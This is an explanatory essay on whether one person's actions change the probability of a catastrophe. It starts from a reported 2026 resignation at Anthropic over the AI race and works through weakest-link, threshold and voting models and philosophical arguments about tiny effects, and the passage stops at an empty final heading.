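# Whether one person's actions change the probability of a catastrophe they think likely

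## How can someone expect a catastrophe and still help to build what may cause it?

Some people believe that advanced AI systems may kill everyone, yet continue to build them. One way to reconcile the belief with the work is to hold that the catastrophe is likely but that one's own work barely changes its probability, and these two beliefs are consistent. Philosophers, economists and game theorists have long studied this kind of reasoning, mostly using voters and polluters as examples, and in September 2026 it became part of a public argument about AI.

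On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). In a series of posts on X he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he objected to the race itself and to the corners that a racing company would eventually have to cut. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking researchers at the AI companies whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or use the moment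 to call for different conditions.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied publicly and agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He thought the risk from current models was low. In the reply as NDTV printed it, he does not explain why he decided to stay.

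Estimates like his are not unusual in the field either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from AI, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. Coxon and Hubinger both believe that AI could kill everyone, yet one left and the other stayed, so that belief doesn't explain why they chose differently.

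### The probability of the catastrophe and the effect of one person

Write P(C) for the probability that the catastrophe happens. People in AI call this number their "p(doom)", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm when millions of outsiders discovered that researchers routinely put it at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. A person's marginal effect is a different quantity:

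marginal effect = P(C if I act) − P(C if I do not)

Suppose an engineer believes that the probability of catastrophe is 30% if she keeps her job. She maintains one component among hundreds. She thinks that if she resigned, the project would run very slightly slower and the probability would fall to 29.9999%, a difference of 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. She can be deeply worried about the 30% risk and still be right that resigning would barely reduce it.

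P(C) limits the marginal effect only very loosely. If the probability is 30% when she stays in her job, it could in principle be anything from 0% to 100% if she leaves. Her effect could therefore be anywhere from plus 30 points (her leaving would certainly prevent the catastrophe) to minus 70 points (her leaving would make it certain). One in a million is within that range, but to conclude that her effect is that small, she needs evidence about her job, not just about the dangers of AI.

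One person's effect can also be large when P(C) is low. Suppose a dam has a 0.1% chance of bursting tonight if the watchman stays at his post and a 1% chance if he goes home. A burst is unlikely either way, but by staying he lowers its probability by 0.9 percentage points, a marginal effect 9,000 times the size of the engineer's.

The "if" in the formula refers to what the act would cause, not what it reveals. When a well-informed engineer quits, observers may raise their estimates of the danger considerably because they suppose she saw something alarming, even if her quitting did not change the danger at all.

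Subtracting in this way means comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the person had acted differently. If a driver gets home in 40 minutes on the motorway and the back road would have taken 50, choosing the motorway saved her ten minutes. Calculating that saving requires both times.

An act is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. Seven friends vote on where to eat, and a Thai restaurant beats a pizzeria by four votes to three. Each of the four votes for the Thai restaurant is pivotal, because switching any one of them would have sent everyone to the pizzeria. The next week the Thai restaurant wins by six to one, and no vote is pivotal, even though the original four vote the same way. Whether an act is pivotal depends on what everybody else does, which a person usually can't know in advance.

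Despite that uncertainty, people can still calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 500 chance of winning £200 has an expected value of 40 pence, although no ticket ever pays 40 pence. The engineer's one in a million can be read in the same way. Her resignation would almost certainly change nothing, but there is a very small chance that it would determine whether the catastrophe happens.

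Axios phrased the public's question as why "we" are racing toward a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us, but no single person decides for that "we". In a collective action problem, each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it. When the front rows at a concert stand to see better, the rows behind them have to stand too, until the whole hall is standing with sore feet and the same view as before. Each person is right that sitting down alone would not help, because they would no longer see the stage, even though everyone would be better off if they all sat.

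The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* paraphrases Coxon as saying that researchers in the AI industry see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

### Four claims inside "it makes no difference"

In the phrase "it's happening anyway," "it" could mean the development of superintelligence or the catastrophe. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 10% or 30% chance doesn't think it is inevitable. At most, they can think the development is inevitable, which leaves open when people do it and how carefully.

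A person who says that their work makes no difference may mean that their share of it is tiny, that the total effort will be enough with or without them, that someone else would do the job, or that nothing anyone does could change the outcome. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

A tiny share is still more than nothing, and testing whether a person's share is tiny means estimating how much slower or worse the work would go with one person fewer. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *Given the above, are there any lines of reasoning*, shows how easily people misunderstand each other on this question. One participant did not expect a "marginal extra researcher" at a leading AI company to improve the odds of a good outcome substantially. Another answered that moving those odds from 20% to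 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. That is an increase of one in ten thousand, a hundred times the invented engineer's effect. Quite possibly, the two would accept the same number and disagree only about whether it is a lot.

A threshold is the level of contributions needed for an outcome to happen. Suppose a town library stays open if 200 residents sign a petition, and 900 sign. One volunteer collected 300 of those signatures, a third of the total, but she had no effect on whether the library stayed open, because the petition would still have had 600 without her. Whether a contribution might change the outcome depends on how far past the threshold the total will land, and how sure anyone can be of that beforehand. If the organisers had expected between 150 and 250 signatures, each one would have had some chance of deciding the outcome.

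The belief that someone else would do the job is about replaceability, the degree to which another person would do the same work. A syndicated article on NDTV about Coxon's resignation predicts that staff who quit over safety "will simply be replaced", but offers no evidence. Evidence would have to come from the labour market and the particular post, and show who would take it, how soon, and how well they would do it. The size of a person's contribution doesn't show how replaceable they are. Nobody else casts a voter's ballot if she stays at home, even though one vote is a minute share of a national election. A surgeon performs nearly all of an operation, but the hospital may have an equally good one on call.

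Calling a catastrophe inevitable is a much stronger claim than saying that one person has little effect on it, because it means the catastrophe would happen even if everyone involved stopped together. A thousand engineers can each have a tiny share in a project and be easy to replace, yet the project would end if all of them and all their possible replacements refused to work on it. If a company could fill an engineer's post in a month, her own refusal may make little difference, but that doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable.

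Coxon does not think the race is inevitable. He wrote that the world is not on track to prevent it and that preventing it may take costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving what AI models can do. Governments may never agree to such a ban, but a poor chance of political agreement does not prove that nothing could work.

### Other reasons for staying

No one knows how many people at AI companies reason that their own work makes little difference to the risk. The phrase "it's happening anyway" is Coxon's, from a question he asked his colleagues. The colleagues who have publicly explained their reasons mostly give different ones, and some say the opposite.

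For example, Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". People who think this way assume that others would build the technology anyway, but they believe their company can make it go better by building it first. Their argument depends on whether that second belief is true.

People who work on safety hope that their own work will reduce the risk. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a thread posted after Coxon's that developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. He said he works on safety research because he hopes it will reduce the chance of extinction. In the terms used above, he hopes that his marginal effect is negative. If it is, his leaving would make the catastrophe slightly more likely.

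The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left the foundation Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its models, has written the fullest account by someone who made this choice. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gives a double-digit probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic destroys the entire future of the human species, and accepts that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He then considers separately what difference the company makes and what difference he would make inside it. He thinks the company is good for the world in expectation, because the useful things it is well placed to do outweigh its "marginal role" in speeding up the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. His case for joining does not depend on that judgement, since one person's work can do good inside an organisation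 that does harm. Someone else could share his P(C) and still reject his estimate of the company's effect or of his own.

Others build because they expect enormous benefits. NDTV reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25%, yet he also promises a world without poverty or disease. Someone who thinks such benefits are worth the risk would build even if the whole decision were theirs, so their argument hardly depends on how much difference they make individually. But Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk, and that even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years while the science of safety improves. The only viable justification he sees for trying to develop superintelligence now is that someone else may develop it otherwise, and he adds that people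 can easily abuse this justification when they simply want to be involved.

Another reason is pay. In a talk excerpted in *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer*, Nielsen, an expert on quantum computing, recalled meeting a senior person at a well-known AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Nielsen asked why they worked there. The person replied, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Marantz (2024) retold the story in *Among the AI Doomsayers*, a New Yorker article, and wondered whether such choices come from greed, a subtle kind of denial or ambition. The phrase "in the meantime" may suggest that the speaker thought they could not change the outcome, though the speaker did not say so.

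Money can also influence people who sincerely give other reasons. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as salesmanship (he does still own shares in OpenAI). Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic's shares for the time being and described the conflict of interest openly. In the comments under his post, another Anthropic employee said they had never noticed such holdings affecting their decisions, and a reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. That seems right, and it also applies to the belief that "it makes no difference", which lets a well-paid person keep their job.

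One way to tell the motives apart is to imagine the invented engineer learning that her staying raises the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, not by one in a million as she had believed. This would remove her reason for staying if that reason was the small size of her effect, but not if she was staying for the house and car.

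## How is one person's effect on the probability of a catastrophe calculated?

The engineer's effect of one in a million was an invented number. To calculate a real one, a person has to know how everyone's contributions combine to cause or prevent the catastrophe. Contributions can add up. One failure can be enough to cause the catastrophe (economists call this a weakest link), or one success can be enough to prevent it (a best shot). Contributions can also have no effect until enough of them accumulate to cross a threshold. The same act can have a large effect under one of these rules and none under another.

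### When contributions add up

Suppose 1,000 workshops in a valley each release a pollutant that adds 0.01 percentage points to a resident's risk of cancer. Closing one workshop lowers the risk by 0.01 points, whatever the other 999 do, and closing all of them lowers it by 10 points. In an additive case like this, a person's marginal effect equals their own contribution, so they can calculate it without knowing what anyone else does.

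The inference from a small contribution to a small effect is sound here, but people tend to apply it to cases where it isn't. One problem is that probabilities can't be added indefinitely, since eleven sources of risk at 10% each would come to 110%.

### When one failure is enough

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary island called Anarchia, where each resident builds the stretch of dyke that crosses their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so its height determines how well everyone is protected. Suppose three residents have built to three metres and a fourth to one. Adding a metre makes the island safer only if the fourth resident does it, but any of the four could flood the island by knocking down their own stretch.

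With a dangerous technology nobody knows in advance which stretch will give way, so each source of danger gets a probability. Imagine ten developers of advanced AI, each with a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. Assume that these risks are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world escapes only if all ten developers avoid disaster. Writing r₁ for the first developer's risk, r₂ for the second's and so on, the probability of catastrophe is one minus the product of all the chances of avoiding it:

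P(C) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r₁₀) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1%

If one developer stops and the other nine carry on exactly as before, the probability falls from 65.13% to 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61.26%. So a developer with a 10% risk adds about 3.9 percentage points to the total, not 10.

The missing six points come from cases in which someone else would have caused the catastrophe anyway. A developer's failure changes the outcome only if all the others succeed, which gives a shortcut:

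one developer's effect = its own risk × the probability that no other developer causes the catastrophe

Here that is 10% × 38.7%, or 3.9%. As the number of developers grows, the catastrophe becomes more likely and the second factor shrinks.

| Developers, each with a 10% risk | Probability of catastrophe | Fall if one stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 19% | 9 points |
| 10 | 65.1% | 3.9 points |
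| 30 | 95.8% | 0.5 points |

Under this rule, when a catastrophe is likely, each developer can do less to prevent it by stopping. But a developer in the group of thirty is as dangerous as the one working alone. Its effect is small only because the 29 others are dangerous too. If those 29 stopped, its effect would return to 10 percentage points.

This also means that the separate effects don't add up to the joint one. If ten developers each calculate an effect of 3.9 points, those effects sum to about 39 points, but the probability would fall by 65 points if all ten stopped. The sum is lower because each developer assumes that the other nine will carry on. Under this rule, caution has a larger effect when others are cautious. If the other nine cut their risks to 1% each, the tenth could lower the probability by 9.1 points by stopping.

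The assumption that developers fail independently is probably wrong to some degree. Developers copy one another's methods, so a flaw in a popular safety technique could cause several of them to fail at once. If all ten would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the probability of catastrophe is 10% instead of 65%, and one developer's withdrawal doesn't change it, because the other nine would still fail in those circumstances. A person's effect can therefore be zero even when the catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

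When the risks are low, the total risk is close to their sum. If ten independent developers each have a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 0.996%, just under the 1% sum, and each developer raises it by almost 0.1 percentage points.

### When one success is enough

Hirshleifer's other rule applies when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anyone's effort might secure it. Suppose five laboratories are searching for a vaccine, and each has an independent 20% chance of finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With four laboratories it would be 59%, so each laboratory adds about 8 percentage points. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten developers, with successes in place of failures.

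A pessimist should draw quite different conclusions in the two cases, though. The fifth laboratory is worth its full 20 points if the other four are hopeless, but a tenth developer's care is worth almost nothing if the other developers are hopeless. Someone who thinks a catastrophe likely because everyone else is careless therefore has a reason to doubt the value of being careful alone, and also a reason to look for a discovery that would protect everybody.

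Hirshleifer expected people to leave more of the work to others under the best-shot rule, where one person's success makes everyone else's effort unnecessary. He expected them to leave less to others under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for another person's lack of effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory results that strongly confirmed both predictions.

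### When nothing happens until enough people contribute

Suppose 1,001 farmers live above an aquifer, a natural underground reservoir, which will collapse if 501 or more of them pump from it this summer. One of them is deciding whether to pump. If 499 or fewer of the others pump, the aquifer will survive whatever she decides, and if 501 or more do, it will collapse whatever she decides. Her pumping is pivotal only if exactly 500 of the other 1,000 pump, so her marginal effect on the probability of collapse is the probability that exactly 500 of them do.

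To calculate it, assume that each of the others pumps with probability p, independently of the rest. Usher (2011), in *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, splits the same problem for elections into two factors. One is the probability of a particular pattern, in which 500 named farmers pump and the other 500 don't. That is p multiplied by itself 500 times, times (1 − p) multiplied by itself 500 times. The other factor is the number of such patterns, that is, the number of ways to choose 500 farmers out of 1,000:

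P(pivotal) = [1000! ÷ (500! × 500!)] × p⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one. There are about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ patterns, and the probability of each one is tiny. When p is 0.5, the two multiply to about 2.5%, a surprisingly large effect for one farmer in a thousand. *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) gives the effect as roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of people, so it only halves when the group becomes four times as large.

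When p is 0.6, the farmer's chance of being pivotal is about 3 in 100 billion. She should expect about 600 of the others to pump, and the actual number will rarely differ from that by more than 30 or so. A total of exactly 500 is more than six standard deviations away (a standard deviation measures how far a total typically strays from its average). The aquifer is practically certain to collapse whether or not she pumps. When p is 0.4, it is practically certain to survive, and her chance of being pivotal is the same. She has almost no influence in either case because the outcome is so predictable.

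The drop is even steeper in larger groups. Usher considers an election with a million other voters. The chance of a tie is just under 0.1% if each is equally likely to vote left or right, but about 1 in 10⁹⁰ if each votes left with probability 0.51.

### Why uncertainty restores influence

Those tiny numbers depend on the farmer knowing p exactly, which she usually won't. She may think most of her neighbours will pump but have only a rough idea of how many.

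If she knows nothing about p, it could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Every number of pumping neighbours from 0 to 1,000 is then equally likely, as Le Breton and colleagues show for voters. Only one of these 1,001 numbers is 500, so her chance of being pivotal is 1 in 1,001. That is almost 30 million times her chance when she knew that p was 0.6.

Her overall chance of being pivotal is an average over all the values that p might have. Nearly all of those values contribute nothing, but the average is the same as if p had a 4% chance of landing in a narrow band around 0.5, where she has a 2.5% chance of being pivotal. That makes her overall chance 4% of 2.5%, or one in a thousand. She would need to know much more to rule out that band altogether than to expect most people to pump.

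| What the farmer believes about p | Her chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 in 40 |
| Exactly 0.6 | 3 in 100 billion |
| Anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65 | about 1 in 130,000 |
| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75 | about 1 in 300 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 in 1,001 |

The best guess about p is 0.6 in three of these rows, yet the answers range from 3 in 100 billion to 1 in 300. The range from 0.45 to 0.75 even gives her more influence than complete ignorance does, because it puts more of the probability close to the threshold. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives a general rule for large groups: the chance of being pivotal is about the probability density at the threshold (how concentrated a person's beliefs are there) divided by the number of people. To estimate their influence, a person therefore needs to know how plausible a near-tie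 is, and their single best guess isn't enough to work that out.

*Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) gives a minimum for one person's chance of being pivotal, with almost no modelling, from the number of other people and the probability of the less likely outcome. Suppose the farmer gives the aquifer a 10% chance of surviving. Draw a bar for each possible number of pumping neighbours, with the height showing its probability, and assume that the bars rise to a single peak and then fall. The peak can't be on both sides of 500, so on at least one side the bars get taller all the way towards the middle. That side holds at least 10% of the probability, spread over 500 bars. The middle bar, which shows the farmer's chance of being pivotal, must be at least as tall as their average, which is 10% divided by 500, or 1 in 5,000. In general, the chance of being pivotal is at least 2u/n, where u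 is the probability of the less likely outcome and n is the number of other people.

This makes it harder to believe consistently that a catastrophe is a serious but uncertain risk and that one has no influence on it. If a catastrophe depends on whether half of a group contributes, a person who puts its probability at 30% can't consistently put their own chance of being pivotal at one in a trillion, unless the group is enormous. They could hold both views if they rejected the assumption that the probability distribution over the number of contributors has a single peak, for example by believing that either nearly everyone or nearly no one will contribute. Ord finds such beliefs implausible before an election. They are more plausible about an industry in which companies copy each other.

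### What elections show

Researchers have studied elections more than any other threshold case, and their estimates of one vote's influence differ wildly. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) discusses an example by the philosopher Jason Brennan, in which a candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. There are 122,293,322 voters, as in the 2004 US presidential election, and each has a 50.5% probability of supporting the candidate. Brennan concluded that a vote for the candidate has an expected value of about $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Other researchers have used the same model with a probability of exactly 50%, which gives each voter a chance of deciding the election of roughly 1 in the square root of the number of voters, or about 1 in 11,000.

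The two assumptions differ by half a percentage point. Ord argues that Brennan in effect assumes a close election that isn't a tie, and then finds that a tie is unlikely. If the expected vote share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of a tie is near 1 in n, where n is the number of voters. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, had already objected to calculations that assume voters know the split in advance, and put the resulting errors at factors of more than 10¹⁰⁰.

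Real elections support the middle answer. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi found that in US and European elections, the chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of voters. Ord also cites the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where control of the upper house came down to a single vote among 2.46 million. Brennan's assumptions imply that such a result should not be expected within the lifetime of the universe.

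In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009), Gelman, Silver and Edlin made the best-known estimate of the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to whoever wins there, so one voter decides the presidency only if that state's electoral votes settle the national result and its other voters split evenly. About a week before the 2008 election, they ran 10,000 simulations based on state polls, with errors that could push many states in the same direction at once. For each state, they calculated the share of simulations in which its electoral votes settled the national result, then estimated the probability of an exact tie within the state in those simulations. They multiplied the two to get the chance that one vote in that state would decide the election.

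California's 55 electoral votes had an 18% chance of deciding the presidential election, but the chance of a tie among the state's millions of voters was only 1 in 100 million. In New Hampshire, the chance of deciding the election was below 1% and the chance of a tie was 1 in 70,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that one person's vote would decide the election. That chance was highest in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million. For an average American voter, it was 1 in 60 million.

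These are estimates, and where the chance is very small, as in one-sided places, they depend at least as much on how far the forecaster allows for surprises as on the voter. With a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance for a voter in Washington, DC, which votes overwhelmingly Democratic, would have been 5 in 10⁸⁵. The three used a curve that gives extreme errors more weight, and got 2 in a trillion. The same change barely affected the estimate for Ohio, where the race was close.

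But allowing for surprises doesn't guarantee anyone a chance of 1 in n. In a discussion under his *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), Gelman pointed out that roughly 20 million people vote in California, but the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million. Another participant imagined a voter who learns just before an election that foreign agents control the voting machines. Her chance of being decisive drops to zero, even if the polls show a perfect tie, because the votes no longer determine the result. The formula for a threshold is therefore reliable only to the extent that there is good reason to believe a threshold exists.

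### Which rule fits AI development?

Different parts of AI development seem to follow different rules. If any one developer could lose control of a system powerful enough to kill everyone, the danger works like the ten independent sources, and safety works like the dyke. Safety research looks more like a best shot, since one good method could serve everybody, but every dangerous developer then has to use it, so the weakest link matters again. Within a company, hundreds of engineers each speed up the work a little, and their effects roughly add up. A treaty that takes effect once enough governments have signed has a threshold, but the weakest-link problem returns if one capable developer stays outside it.

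One person's effect usually passes through more than one of these layers, as a vote affects a national election through the result in its state. Suppose an engineer's work adds 0.01 percentage points to her company's 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and nine other developers have risks of 10% each. She raises the world's risk by 0.01 points multiplied by the 38.7% chance that none of the others causes the catastrophe, or about 4 in 100,000. Someone has to estimate the 0.01 points without a formula.

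When one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, a developer's recklessness can raise the probability far more than its restraint would lower it. If ten careful developers each have an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total probability is 9.6%. If one of them stops altogether, the probability falls to 8.6%, and it reaches zero only if all ten stop. If instead one becomes reckless and its risk rises to 50%, the total probability rises to 54%.

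This imbalance exists partly because a developer that starts with a 1% risk has only that 1% to remove. Once a developer has become reckless, it can undo the whole 45-point increase by becoming careful again, and none of the other nine can reduce the risk nearly as much by improving its own conduct. So a careful developer may be right that stopping would hardly help, but it can't infer from this how much harm it would do by cutting corners.

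## Does a tiny effect count when the stakes are very large?

The hypothetical engineer raises the probability of catastrophe by one in a million if she keeps her job. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, her staying causes 8,000 expected deaths (8 billion divided by one million). She will almost certainly cause no deaths, but there is a one in a million chance that she causes all 8 billion.

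### Why fear for oneself does not deter

To weigh that risk against a salary, suppose each person would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. Economists describe this as valuing a life at $10 million. By staying, the engineer raises her own risk of death by one in a million, which costs her $10. She raises everyone else's risk by the same amount, for a total cost of $80 billion across 8 billion people.

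| Her marginal effect | Expected deaths | Cost to her | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 1 cent | $80 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $10 | $80 billion |
| 1 in a thousand | 8 million | $10,000 | $80 trillion |

Suppose the job pays $300,000 more than she could earn elsewhere. If she cares only about herself, she will take the job and accept the $10 risk. She may be terrified of the catastrophe, but resigning would barely lower her own risk of dying in it. Self-interest alone would make her leave only if her work raised the probability by three percentage points, which is 30,000 times as much as it does. People can therefore help to build something they believe may kill them without being reckless about their own lives.

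Even a little concern for other people changes the result. If she gave each stranger's life one 250,000th of the weight of her own, the risk to others would count for $320,000 in her decision, more than the extra pay.

The dollar figures only make sense for small risks. At $10 million per person, the world's population would be worth $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world economy produces in a year. The figures also leave out future generations and any good her work might do.

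### Small chances

Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it can be a mistake to disregard a chance of one in a million. The argument appears in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", which begins with the mistake of crediting each person with a share of what a group achieves. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. Dividing the credit among five rescuers would give each of them 20 lives, which seems better than ten, but the fifth rescuer adds nothing and leaves ten people to die. Parfit therefore judged an act by the difference it makes to the outcome.

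He put the chance that one vote in a large, closely divided state would decide a US presidential election at about one in 100 million. There were about 200 million Americans, so the expected total benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the average benefit to each American if that candidate won. A voter who cares about everyone would therefore have reason to vote if that average benefit was more than half the burden of voting.

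Parfit accepted that it may be irrational to consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but he thought a nuclear engineer should consider the same chance of killing a million people. He also pointed out that small chances add up when people take them repeatedly. If 100 reactors each had 10,000 components, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there would be one catastrophe a day on average.

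Both of Parfit's reasons apply to the AI engineer. Her one-in-a-million chance affects 8 billion people, and other people are taking the same chance. If 1,000 engineers each raised the probability of catastrophe by one in a million and their effects added up, the total increase would be 0.1 percentage points, or 8 million expected deaths.

### Small effects

A person can also have an effect that is certain but too small for anyone to notice. The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave an example in 1975, summarised in *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College. A hundred villagers each have 100 baked beans for lunch. A hundred bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch, but each bandit could claim to have harmed nobody, because no villager would miss a single bean.

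Under Glover's principle of divisibility, when many undetectable contributions add up to a harm, each contribution counts as a fraction of that harm rather than as zero. Each bandit took 100 beans, the number in one lunch, so he did as much harm as if he had stolen one villager's entire lunch. Glover did not apply the principle to elections or other cases with a sharp threshold.

He also described a "size illusion". Someone who gives money to famine relief can't make a significant difference to the famine, and may conclude that they can't make a significant difference to anyone. But the money might save a person's life, which is just as valuable to that person however many others are starving.

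Parfit reached a similar conclusion from an example in which 1,000 people each have a pint of water and 1,000 thirsty men are in a desert. If the people pour their pints into a cart and the water is shared equally among the men, each person gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice. If an unnoticeable benefit were no benefit, raising each man's share from a tenth of a pint to a full pint in such steps wouldn't relieve anybody's thirst. Parfit therefore thought that pain could become less bad without the sufferer noticing. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people shouldn't ignore such effects but found Parfit's arguments for this highly questionable.

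The dispute over unnoticeable pain matters less for a catastrophe that kills people, because death does not come in amounts too small to notice. The engineer's contribution is a small chance of an enormous harm, and whether it counts depends on whether their actions actually change the probability of that harm.

### One purchase in 25

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) argued that people who seem to make no difference often have a small chance of making a large one. Its main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose the butcher orders 25 more chickens from the farm only after customers have bought 25.

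Of every 25 purchases, 24 have no effect on his orders, and one triggers an order for 25 chickens. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of making the purchase that triggers the order:

expected effect = 1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The shopper doesn't need to know that the number is 25. If the butcher ordered 100 chickens after every 100 sales, each purchase would have a 1 in 100 chance of triggering an order for 100 chickens, so its expected effect would still be one chicken.

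Kagan then corrected a simplification. A shopper is pivotal only if the day's total is a multiple of 25. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, every one of them is pivotal, because the butcher would have ordered nothing if any of them had bought something else. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, but he would have done the same after 66 sales, so none of the 67 is pivotal. That includes the person who bought the fiftieth chicken and seemed to trigger the second order. If the shopper has no reason to think any remainder more likely than another, the chance that the total is a multiple of 25 is still 1 in 25.

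The last assumption is important. Kagan imagined a shopper who learns from a reliable source that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. The shopper then knows that buying one will make no difference, and Kagan accepted that the purchase harms no chickens. But he thought shoppers almost never have such information.

### Buffers

Budolfson (2018) objected in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know enough to put the chance of one act making a difference far lower than Kagan supposed. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

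A purchase causes Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts only if exactly 18,000 other shirts sell that month, which is far more than he ever sells. Suppose his monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance that exactly 18,000 other shirts sell is then about 1 in 80 billion, so the expected effect of a purchase is about six hundred-millionths of a shirt. Someone reasoning like Kagan's shopper might instead put the chance at 1 in 5,000, which would make the expected effect one shirt.

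Budolfson thought that real supply chains have such buffers too. Supermarkets and wholesalers reliably have leftover meat, which they sell for dog food. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, even if the price changes slightly. Someone who turns off a light changes the voltage in the neighbourhood too little for the power station to detect.

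Budolfson showed that the average effect of everyone's acts can be very different from the expected effect of one more act. But a buffer doesn't always cancel the effect of a purchase permanently. Budolfson stipulated that Richard's shirts disintegrate after a month. If Richard could store the unsold ones, each sale would leave one fewer shirt in stock and bring the next print run slightly closer. Similarly, losing a week of an engineer's work may not delay a project if her team would have spent a week waiting for another team anyway. If the team has no slack, the project may finish late.

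Norcross defended the original argument and added that even quite different calculations could count against buying meat. He is right that the effect need not equal the average. If a purchase caused an expected tenth of a chicken's suffering, that could outweigh the pleasure of a meal. But six hundred-millionths of a chicken's suffering would be much less likely to outweigh it.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that buffers stop a person from making a difference only if other people's behaviour is predictable. When a social movement is urging people to give up meat, nobody can be sure that demand will stay far from the next threshold. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons should suspect that others are too.

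Chappell also argued that a buffer large enough to excuse one person may excuse the whole group. Suppose 500 people are deciding whether to buy Richard's shirts. If all of them did, he would sell about 15,500, still far below 18,001. The 500 together would have almost no effect on how many he prints, so excusing each of them does not excuse a harm that the group could prevent. If 5,000 people are deciding, they could raise sales to 20,000. If every total from 15,000 to 20,000 is then equally likely, each buyer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 shirts, so the expected effect of one purchase is again one shirt, as Kagan said.

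I'd expect this reply to work when people are unsure about one another, but it doesn't cover every case.

If all 5,000 are known to be staying away, sales remain near 15,000 and one extra buyer again has almost no effect, though 5,000 extra buyers would have a large effect. So a group can have influence that no member has alone, if each member can safely predict that the rest won't act.

### Sunday drives

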